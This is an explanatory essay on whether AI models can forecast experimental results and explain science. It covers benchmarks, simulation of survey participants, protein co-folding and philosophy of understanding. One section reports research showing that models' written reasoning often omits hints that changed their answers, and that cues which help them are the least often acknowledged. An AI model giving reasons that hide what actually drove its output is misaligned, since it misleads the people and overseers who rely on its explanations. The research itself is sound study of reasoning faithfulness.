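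Several models answered 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten letters. OpenAI's GPT-3 was right on 45%, and two other models on 50% and 20%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-3 also answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but it got the right answer when the prompt added that most people say the metal is heavier, "but in reality". The added words contain no physics and only signal that the obvious answer is wrong, so the model's success depended on how people talk about trick questions.

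GPT-4 answered all 20 chain questions correctly, though an earlier version of the test was online before OpenAI trained GPT-4. It also correctly answered all six questions about invented things with names like "Quab" and "Wahrg", and it can't have been reciting facts about those. But the questions supplied the causal links, and a program could follow them without knowing anything about causes in the real world.

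Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, dispute the first step of the argument. They point out that a system that learns passively can still learn from interventions, because scientific papers describe interventions and their results. Those results are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper.

Their main experiment used simulated systems of five connected variables, A to E. An expert changed each variable in turn, worked out the connections and then used them to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned by imitating this expert. In all the systems it trained on, D had no effect on E. The researchers then tested it on new systems in which E depended mostly on D. The network changed the variables itself, discovered the connection and came close to the best possible score.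 It matched the expert's choices more closely than simpler strategies based on correlations did.

They also gave a language model called Chinchilla a written puzzle in which colour, shape or texture secretly determined which object was correct. The model saw four worked examples involving only two of these features, and then had to experiment to find that the third one mattered. It succeeded only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

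These results refute the claim that a passive learner can only repeat causal links it has already seen. They give less support to the idea that models can predict experimental results, because the network and Chinchilla both experimented before giving their final answers, an advantage that someone forecasting an experiment doesn't have. The systems were also tiny compared with a brain.

The reply refutes the claim that causal learning from text is impossible, but the rest of the conjecture is hard to test. A skeptic can nearly always suppose that a correct answer came from a similar sentence among the trillions of words in the training data, and Zečević and colleagues admit that tracing such sources is probably infeasible. It is more useful to test models on unreported experiments and on altered versions of familiar ones.

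### New survey experiments

Social scientists have gone furthest in testing predictions of unreported experiments. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict how messages would affect Americans' survey answers, and reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 70 experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments used nationally representative samples and followed plans registered beforehand.

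The team gave GPT-4 the message, the survey question and a description of an imaginary person, and asked it to estimate how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary people, with and without the message, and took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. The predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts.

The correlation stayed high for the unpublished studies, which were new to GPT-4 but not unusual. Their participants were American adults who read something and answered questions about it, and a model trained on many similar studies could predict the results by combining the results of those studies. The team also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many ways of achieving the same goal. The correlations were lower across their 606 effects.

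A lower correlation is partly to be expected. If all the messages in a megastudy have the same goal, their effects may differ only slightly, which makes them hard to rank even for someone who understands persuasion. Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as GPT-4 on the megastudies, which also suggests that the task was harder for everyone.

GPT-4 had more trouble predicting the size of effects. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expects an effect of 8 points when the true effect is 4 will recruit about a quarter of the people needed.

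If the predicted effects were always twice as large as the real ones, researchers could halve them. But they had to compare the predictions with real experiments to learn that ratio, and they would have to repeat the comparison in any setting where the ratio might differ. Someone who knew why the messages worked might estimate the effect in a new setting without that comparison.

Other tests point to weaknesses when the setting changes. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes work in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of published field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, with roughly 78% accuracy, but did worse on studies about gender or outside Western countries. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 154 psychology experiments, the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main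 effect is the overall difference that a factor makes, and an interaction occurs when that difference depends on another factor, as when a message persuades young people but not old ones.

Interactions are therefore a small-scale version of changed conditions. A forecaster who knows that a message usually works can predict the main effect, but predicting when the message won't work requires knowing something about how it works. The comparison may understate GPT-4's accuracy on interactions, because they are usually harder to detect in the original studies, and some of those it failed to predict may not have been real.

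### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Researchers who simulate people often check that the simulated answers look like those of real people, because they don't yet have a real experiment to compare with. But a simulation can pass this check and still get an experiment's result wrong. Suppose real people rate their support for a policy at 60 out of 100 on average, and at 62 after reading a message. A simulation that gives 59 and 64 looks realistic, but its effect is 5 points instead of 2. One that gives 80 and 82 is unrealistic but gets the effect right.

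In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (April 2026), Li and Ji tested how much this matters. They used a study of 59,508 people in 62 countries that had tried 11 ways of changing what people believe and do about climate change. Three language models simulated each participant from a profile. Li and Ji compared the simulations with two simple statistical formulas fitted to people's real answers, measuring all errors on a scale of 0 to 100.

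| Source of the predictions | Average error in people's answers | Average error in the effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Fitted formulas | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were nearly as good as the formulas at reproducing answers but about half as accurate on effects. The formulas' advantage isn't surprising, because they learned from real answers in this study. It is more worrying that the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10 across countries, so how well the models reproduced a country's answers gave almost no indication of how accurate they were on effects there.

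Choosing a prompt for its realism could even increase the error in the predicted effects. Giving the models examples of answers from similar people made all three models' simulated answers more realistic, but increased that error in eight of nine comparisons. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effects on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages, either paraphrasing them, removing their persuasive force or reversing it. A model that represents why a message works should predict a smaller effect, or even an opposite one, after a reversal. Reversing a message about scientific consensus lowered the predicted effect on belief by about 4.5 points, but lowered the predicted effect on action by only 1.3 points. Removing the message's persuasive force raised the predicted effect on action by 3.5 points.

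A likely reason is that the models treated actions as following from beliefs. In the human data, beliefs and actions correlated at only 0.11, since many people who worry about the climate do little about it. In the answers simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39.

Another prompt asked the models to reason from a theory of how values and beliefs lead to behaviour. This reduced the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. But it also raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75, even further from the human figure, so the simulated people became less like real ones in a respect that matters for explaining what they do.

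All three models in the study were small and cheap, so stronger ones may do better. But the gap between realistic answers and accurate effects is partly arithmetic, so a stronger model would need testing on effects too.

### Changing the pocket

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered familiar protein cases until the usual answer should have been wrong. A co-folding program predicts how a protein folds together with a smaller molecule, such as a drug, that may fit into a pocket on the protein's surface.

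One of their examples was an enzyme whose pocket holds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what held the ATP in place. In another version, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should block the pocket. The programs, including AlphaFold 3, largely kept placing ATP in its original position, even when this made atoms overlap.

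The edits left most of the enzyme's amino acid chain unchanged, so it still resembled relatives whose published structures have ATP in that pocket. The programs could still use the correlation between this kind of enzyme and the position of ATP, even though the edits had removed the physical reason for it. Placing ATP there anyway is the same sort of mistake as folding part of myoglobin as if the missing helices were still present.

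The task partly explains these errors. The programs have to place the molecule somewhere and can't report that it wouldn't bind, although they can report low confidence in a position. A program might therefore put the ATP in the pocket even if it represented the pocket as unable to bind ATP, because no other position was better. But this doesn't explain the worst predictions, which have atoms overlapping in ways that are impossible in a real molecule. Still, a program can represent some of the physics, as ESMFold does with charge, even when a strong statistical pattern overrides it in the prediction.

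### Ranking laboratory experiments

Tests based on wet-lab experiments, which involve real chemicals or cells, are closer to ordinary scientific work. The benchmark by Tu and colleagues has 116 tasks from chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. It tests agents, which are language models that can search the web, install scientific software and run calculations for up to eight hours. In one task, an agent has to rank 13 versions of a reaction, identical except for one additive, by how much product they yield.

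The score for a group of n experiments is the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured position. With five experiments, swapping two neighbours gives a score of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and a completely reversed ranking gives −1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average on the 100 public tasks, at 0.478. Its average was 0.491 before an adjustment for the 56 tasks it refused on safety grounds. In a typical run, the agents overall put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

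The other 16 tasks came from unpublished experiments, so no agent could find the answers online or remember them from training. Twelve of the 13 agents still ranked these experiments better than chance. Journals hadn't selected the results, and no author had written an introduction around them, so this is good evidence of a skill that doesn't depend on cues from publication.

That skill was very uneven. All 13 agents ranked one group of battery liquids by electrical conductivity almost perfectly, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. When the task was to rank the liquids by the range of voltages they can withstand, the 12 agents that received a score got between −0.55 and 0.07. Conductivity depends heavily on well-known properties of a solvent, such as how easily it flows, whereas the voltage range depends on reactions at the electrodes. Someone who saw only the conductivity scores might have concluded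 that the agents understood these liquids.

#### Agreement without accuracy

The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. If the agents shared only what they got right, their rankings would have a correlation of only about 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11 with one another. They must therefore also share many assumptions that don't match the results. When a scientist gets the same answer from several models, their agreement is weaker evidence for that answer than it seems.

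One assumption the agents share is that more of something will have a larger effect. When experiments differed in a quantity such as temperature or concentration, a quarter of the agents' rankings followed that quantity almost perfectly, in either increasing or decreasing order, but only 11% of the measured rankings did. In a task about a strain sensor at four temperatures, ten agents ranked its response in order of temperature. The real order was almost unrelated to temperature, and they scored 0.222 or −0.222. Claude Opus 5.5 instead modelled the contacts between grains in the sensor's film and scored 0.978.

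The benchmark probably makes this habit look worse than it is. Tu and colleagues left out series of experiments whose results simply rise or fall with one quantity, because an agent could score highly on them by extending the trend. They also chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly by the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In ordinary laboratory work, predicting a simple trend may be correct more often. But experts can recognise some of the cases where it won't be, and these tasks are meant to test whether the agents can too.

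#### Precise calculations of the wrong thing

Some agents ran long simulations of a quantity that didn't govern the result. In one task, they had to rank eight compounds by fluorescence quantum yield, the share of absorbed light that a compound gives off again. The yield depends on how fast the compound emits light and how fast it loses energy in other ways. Four agents ranked the compounds mainly by emission strength and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Five ranked them by these other losses and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. All nine used quantum chemistry calculations that took hours.

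The agents that failed used a real cause of fluorescence, but their causal model left out a part that mattered more in this experiment. A causal model therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions.

A rougher approach sometimes worked better than one that sounds more scientific. In a task about how firmly 271 hydrogels stick to glass, the ten agents that scored above 0.5 all had the right direction for the main links between ingredients and stickiness. An agent that calculated how strongly the ingredients bind to silica, the main component of glass, scored −0.38. The way single molecules bind to a surface may be a poor guide to how hard it is to pull off a whole gel.

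More computation didn't help either. GPT-6 Astra ran at two reasoning settings, and the higher one typically took 4.8 times as long on the same task. The higher setting's average was slightly lower, by 0.022, and the data make an improvement of more than 0.031 unlikely. Agents that revised a first ranking lost as much as they gained. Extra time can make a calculation more precise, but it doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong quantity to calculate.

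This only weakly supports Luo and colleagues' suspicion that step-by-step reasoning adds little to scientific forecasts. Both settings involved a good deal of reasoning, so we can't tell from the comparison how the model would have done with none.

### Knowing when a result is predictable

A forecaster who recognises unfamiliar conditions can do much less harm than one who doesn't, even if both are wrong equally often. *SciPredict*, from April 2026, tested this on 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers. Models and human experts had to predict each result and rate how predictable it was without running the experiment.

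The experts were right about 20% of the time on average, but their accuracy ranged from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the result or how confident they were.

At these accuracy rates, an expert who rates 80 of 100 questions as unpredictable and 20 as predictable would get 4 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 right, for an average of 20%. A laboratory that skipped an experiment only when the expert called its result predictable would be right about 80% of the experiments it skipped. That figure would fall to 20% if the laboratory relied instead on a model with the same average, whose accuracy was the same whether or not it called a result predictable.

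On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident. But Luo and colleagues measured confidence by perplexity, while the models in *SciPredict* had to state theirs, and stated confidence may leave out information that the models' probabilities contain. The questions also differ, since many in *SciPredict* require a number or a written answer instead of a choice between two options.

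Agents in the laboratory ranking tasks also judged their own accuracy poorly. In the 63 reports where an agent wrote down the score it expected, the typical expectation was 0.61 and the typical result was 0.49, and the correlation between expected and actual scores was only 0.13. Tu and colleagues suggest that the agents checked how much their rankings changed when they adjusted the details of a calculation, but not whether they were calculating the right thing. In the strain sensor task, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 described its confidence as low, but its ranking was almost perfect.

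A causal model can help someone judge whether a result is predictable. Someone who knows that two mechanisms push a result in opposite directions, but not which is stronger, has a reason to call the result unpredictable. They might miss this conflict if they knew only how similar experiments came out. The ratings in *SciPredict* don't prove that the experts reasoned this way, because they may have learned from experience which kinds of question they tend to get wrong.

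The models also struggled to judge which facts were relevant. Background knowledge supplied by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background knowledge first, their accuracy often fell, because they brought in misleading assumptions and irrelevant details. Adding the experts' facts to the models' own usually didn't make up for the loss.

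## Can a predictor give scientists an explanation?

An accurate forecast can save a laboratory an experiment even if nobody knows how the model produced it. But scientists usually also want to know why a result occurs, and they can't learn that from the forecast alone. Some researchers think this limitation matters less than it seems, because scientists' own explanations are often less reliable than they look.

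### The case for aiming at prediction

In a 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics, Leo Breiman complained that most statisticians assume a simple formula for how nature produced their data, then draw conclusions from it without checking how well it predicts. If the formula is a poor imitation of nature, the conclusions may be wrong. In one of his examples, which used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, a standard formula predicted survival incorrectly roughly 17% of the time. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong roughly 12% of the time. Breiman then scrambled one variable at a time to see which ones the forest relied on, and they weren't the ones the standard formula had singled out. So he valued accuracy partly as a way to learn what matters in nature.

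Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall made a similar case for psychology in 2017, arguing that psychologists had concentrated on explaining behaviour and ended up with theories that could rarely predict it. This happens partly because an explanation can fit old data by luck. Suppose a psychologist tries to explain an outcome in 40 people using 20 traits that are unrelated to it. A weighted sum of the traits, fitted to those 40 people, will still account for about half the variation in the outcome on average (20/39). The psychologist could tell a plausible story about the traits with the largest weights, but the sum would be useless for predicting the outcome in 40 new people.

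The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* considers the argument that taxpayers presumably fund science for its practical benefits rather than for the beauty of understanding. The United States spends around $200 million a year on its National Endowment for the Arts and more than $50 billion on its two main science agencies. If opaque models led to better drugs and to brain stimulation that stops seizures, most people would probably be content.

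Yarkoni and Westfall seem right that an explanation which predicts nothing new deserves little trust, but that doesn't mean a good predictor can replace an explanation. The pneumonia program predicted deaths well, but using it to decide whom to send home would have killed people.

### What a forecast leaves out

The Transmitter's essay concludes by defending explanation because a theory is short enough to keep in mind. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with four variables. A neuroscientist can work through a rough version of the theory mentally: sodium rushes into the cell, potassium flows out more slowly, and the result is a spike. A large neural network doesn't have to be that simple, so neuroscientists who train one on brain recordings may end up understanding neither the network nor the brain.

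The Transmitter compares such networks to Ptolemy's astronomy, which used circles moving on circles to predict the planets' positions tolerably well for over a thousand years. It adds that accuracy barely improved when Newton's theory replaced Ptolemy's. This leaves out Kepler, whose ellipses had already made the predictions much more accurate. But the point holds for the step from Kepler to Newton, which explained much more and improved the planetary tables only a little.

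Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick make a similar argument in *Neuron*. They write that large models trained on brain data predict that data well, but that neuroscientists still have to connect what the models compute with mechanisms in the brain.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists may not even notice what is missing. They describe "illusions of understanding", in which scientists with a reliable predictor may mistake its accuracy for their own grasp of the subject. They may also gradually limit themselves to the questions the tool can answer and believe these are all the questions worth asking, or treat the tool as neutral although it reflects the assumptions of the people whose work it was trained on. In the laboratory ranking tasks, for example, a chemist who consulted several agents might have taken their shared errors for a consensus.

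Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools can make scientists think they understand more than they do, but they don't measure how often this happens. Researchers could test this fairly easily by letting neuroscientists use a model for a month, then taking it away and asking them what would happen if someone silenced the hippocampus an hour later than usual. Only those who had gained some understanding, and not just confidence, should answer better than they would have before using the model.

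### Does it matter that nobody can read the network?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model whose workings they can't follow. In her view the bigger obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that sorts photographs of moles has little link uncertainty. Sullivan contrasts this with a network meant to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. There was little independent evidence that facial features indicate sexual orientation, and the network could have been responding to grooming or pose.

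By this standard, the most useful evidence about BrainBench comes from tests of publication cues and changed conditions. They can strengthen or weaken the link between a language model and the brain, and they don't require reading the model's weights. The results so far leave the link fairly uncertain.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, replies that a strong link isn't enough, because even excellent evidence that a network tracks real correlations wouldn't give anyone an explanation. One of Sullivan's own cases, a network called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from health records. A doctor who reads its output learns that a patient will probably develop a disease, but not why.

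Beisbart asks when a scientist who learns from a network that something is so also understands why it is so. Drawing on several theories of understanding, he arrives at these conditions:

- There is an explanation: an argument that leads to the result, contains nothing irrelevant, and includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its main respects.
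- The scientist accepts it.
- The scientist can use it, for example to work out what would happen if the facts were slightly different.
- The scientist has good reasons for accepting it.

A network's prediction can always be written as an argument. If x is the input, y the output and f the function that the network computes, the argument runs:

1. The system starts in state x.
2. Systems of this kind go from any state x to f(x).
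3. So the system will end in state y = f(x).

This argument has the form Hempel wanted, but its second premise amounts to "the world does whatever the network computes". The function f may contain a law or a mechanism, but unless somebody finds it, the scientist has no explanation to accept or use, so the other conditions aren't met either.

A traditional weather simulation is also far too complicated to follow step by step. But its programmers put the equations of fluid flow into it, so they know which laws its forecasts rest on. Beisbart compares such a simulation with a set of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 on past weather, using almost no meteorology. The networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather centre, but no one could say which laws, if any, they relied on.

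Scientists can learn more from a network by running it many times with different inputs. Beisbart discusses a climate example in which Knüsel and Baumberger ran a trained model with and without the warming influence of human emissions. The model reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when they included that influence, which suggests that emissions are at least part of the cause. A neuroscientist could similarly ask a language model to predict the results of fifty variants of the maze experiment and note which changes affect its predictions.

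Changing one input to a predictor shows whether that input affects the forecast only if the change doesn't also alter something else that affects it. That condition is hard to meet with text. If a neuroscientist rewrites a description so that the cells go silent an hour later, the new version may also read like a control experiment, for which authors usually report no effect. The forecast might change because of the timing or because the description resembles a control.

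Beisbart's conditions may be too strict in one respect. He doubts that a scientist who must run the network to answer "what if" questions has the required ability, since the understanding would then belong to the scientist and the computer together. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) prefer the looser notion of "pragmatic understanding", meaning skill in using one's knowledge and tools to reach scientific aims reliably. They note that some astronomers didn't regard simulations as real theory twenty years ago, and that they are now an ordinary part of the field.

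Even the looser notion is demanding, because the user has to know when to rely on the tool. Astronomers learned when to rely on simulations by checking them against observations over many years. For language models, the *SciPredict* results are discouraging, because the models' ratings of how predictable a result was did not indicate whether they would predict it correctly.

### Can scientists trust the reasons a model gives?

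A neuroscientist could ask the model why it predicts worse memory. It will produce a fluent answer, perhaps about replay during sleep. Researchers have tested whether such answers include what actually affected the model's output.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is honest by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In an early test by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily honest.

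*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Individual models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and a model's training method affected the rate more than its size did. These figures are somewhat uncertain because it is hard to judge whether a passage acknowledges a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

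It also matters which text the scientist reads. Many models write a long draft, their "thinking", before the answer proper. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 answers that a hint had changed:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with about 88% for someone who also read the thinking. The count is based on keywords, though, so it may include drafts that mention the hint without identifying it as the reason for the answer.

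Forecasts of experiments are probably a harder case than any of these. A planted hint is one sentence, and the researchers know what to look for. A model couldn't easily point to a pattern spread over thousands of papers, even if it reported its reasons as well as it could. Some evidence also suggests that models are least likely to mention the cues that help them. Young describes work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints attached. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. In a forecasting test, researchers most want to know about the cues that lead to right answers.

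A correct explanation also doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to apply them. About 94% of the definitions were right, but the models often failed to recognise or write examples of the same concepts. GPT-4o, for instance, explained correctly that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme that well would rarely make that mistake. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the result suggests that a good explanation is less reliable evidence of the rest of Hills's abilities in a model than in a student.

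#### People misreport their reasons too

In an experiment from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

Experts can also be wrong about how they make their judgments. Psychologists can fit a weighted sum to an expert's judgments, as Goldberg did, and compare the weights with the ones the expert claims to use. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such comparisons in 1971 and found that stockbrokers and clinicians mostly used a few factors and typically overstated how much they relied on minor ones.

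So it would be unfair to demand that a model report its reasons perfectly, and scientists don't need it to. A half-remembered talk may have led a neuroscientist to suspect that replay matters, but other people can still test that claim directly. They can treat a model's stated reason the same way, as a hypothesis, and then it hardly matters whether that reason really produced the forecast.

A model's record of accurate forecasts is evidence for whatever process produced them. If the model's explanation describes some other process, the record is not evidence for the explanation. This matters a great deal when a scientist skips testing the explanation and concludes that it is probably right because the model usually is.

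### From a network to an equation

Scientists can also work out an explanation from the network's behaviour. Beisbart discusses the best-known success, in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on the real motions of the sun, planets and large moons.

They didn't use an ordinary network. Theirs treated each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link, and it had to compute one quantity per link, the force. It then obtained each body's acceleration from

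aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) · Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ, with Fᵢⱼ = −Fⱼᵢ

where mᵢ is the mass of body i and Fᵢⱼ is the force on it from body j. These are Newton's second and third laws, which the researchers built in. Training adjusted the masses and the rule for the force until the predicted accelerations matched the real ones. A program then searched for a short formula that reproduced the network's forces, a method called symbolic regression, and it found that the force is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance.

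The search has to favor short formulas, because a long enough formula can fit any data. Suppose the network gives forces of 16, 4 and 1 at distances of 1, 2 and 4. The formula 16/r² fits all three, and so does 3.5r² − 22.5r + 35. At a distance of 8, the first predicts a force of 0.25 and the second predicts 79.

Once scientists have the short formula, they can do everything on Beisbart's list without the network. They can check the formula, apply it to a new planet and teach it to students.

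Vafa and colleagues used the same kind of search on their orbit network and got a nonsensical result. Their network had no part set aside for a force, so nothing in its training required it to compute one. Lemos and colleagues knew that planetary motion comes from forces between pairs of bodies and left only the form of the force to be discovered. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He adds that the search showed only that certain numbers in the network match Newton's forces; people had to recognise them as forces.

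This limits the method in neuroscience, where researchers often don't know which intermediate steps to build into the network. If they suspected that memory depends on replay, they could build a network that has to predict memory by way of replay, then look for a formula linking the two. If memory does depend on replay, they would learn how. But the network could fit well even if they had chosen the wrong intermediate step, and the formula would then describe a relationship that doesn't exist.

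Astronomers have been unimpressed by rediscovered equations for another reason. Ting and colleagues say that papers reporting them have had little effect on astronomy because progress there depends mainly on new observations. Their example is the evolution of galaxies, where astronomers already know the relevant laws and their simulations reproduce much of what they observe. They still want to know which processes matter at which scale and how particular kinds of galaxy came about, and they couldn't learn that from a shorter equation.

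### When the theory is already known

None of this is a reason to think current models can't reason about science. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 each.

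In one problem, the agent had to find a quantity called the Page time for a certain kind of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. An earlier paper had solved the five-dimensional version, and the agent had to adapt its equations, solve them numerically and handle points where they break down. GPT-6 Astra adapted the equations, while two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as one would expect from a system that relies on the closest published case. GPT-6 Astra also got 46 of the 50 problems right without web access, so it must have learned many specialised formulas from its training text.

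At first Chandra and colleagues thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the experts, the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions. This may be common. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests and found that only 12 were real physics errors by the model.

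The same model did much worse at forecasting economics experiments in Vivalt's test. Some of its error was noise that nobody could have predicted, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the kind of task probably matters too. In a physics calculation, the theory and the set-up determine the answer, so a solver who makes no mistakes will reach it. In many experiments, nobody knows which mechanisms are at work or how strong they are, and careful deduction can't supply that information. Doubts about what a forecast shows therefore apply mainly to empirical fields such as neuroscience and psychology.

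The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, which is closer to discovering a law than to applying one. This is suggestive, but one failure is very weak evidence, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. As of October 2026, AI agents had solved major open problems in mathematics but hadn't made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because calculation comes late, after someone has built a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, agents that get stuck are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem, and the new problems agents propose dwell on details that physicists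 find dull. They offer these as impressions and say other physicists may have had different ones.

### Models that have read only old texts

If a model wrote down a good new theory, its opacity would not matter, because scientists could check and use the theory as they would a colleague's. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed testing this ability by training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

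Several teams have tried something similar. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), summarises a *Nature* report on their results, which are mostly failures. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. He described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It didn't develop this further, and most of its answers only imitated the physics writing of the period.

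The model was small. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that it had 3.3 billion weights and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text, roughly a ninetieth of what Llama 2 learned from. A model of that size wouldn't be expected to do original physics even if it were trained on modern text, so this model's failure is weak evidence about what larger ones could do.

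*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on text from before 1931. Given a few examples, it could write some correct programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after its training texts end. The team also measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. This probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. As with BrainBench, some of the effect may come from phrasing, such as words nobody used in 1930.

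Levine and colleagues present such models as free of leaked knowledge because of how they are built, but this has proved hard to achieve. According to Zhang Jiaxin, old documents often carry wrong dates or get mixed up when libraries digitise them, and the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. If such a model produced relativity, researchers would first need to check whether its training data included a later textbook.

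Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that larger models of the same kind would fail too. Induction, or generalising from many cases, can't explain Einstein's discovery, because very few observations at the time conflicted with Newton's theory. Deduction can't either, because it starts from axioms and Einstein had to find new ones. Zahavy concludes that discovery requires a third ability, abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain what one sees. He thinks a language model could plausibly prove the theorems if given Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally incapable" of reaching those assumptions itself.

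The argument gives good reason to think that Einstein did something other than summarise data, but it is much weaker as proof that a language model can't do the same. A model could propose many candidate axioms by recombining old ideas and then use deduction to discard the bad ones. An AI system provided a partial counterexample in May 2026, when it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked with Vafa on the orbit network, told *Nature* that this was a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions. He also thought that, unlike Einstein, it had combined ideas already in the literature. He suggests judging scientific AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by how accurately they predict.
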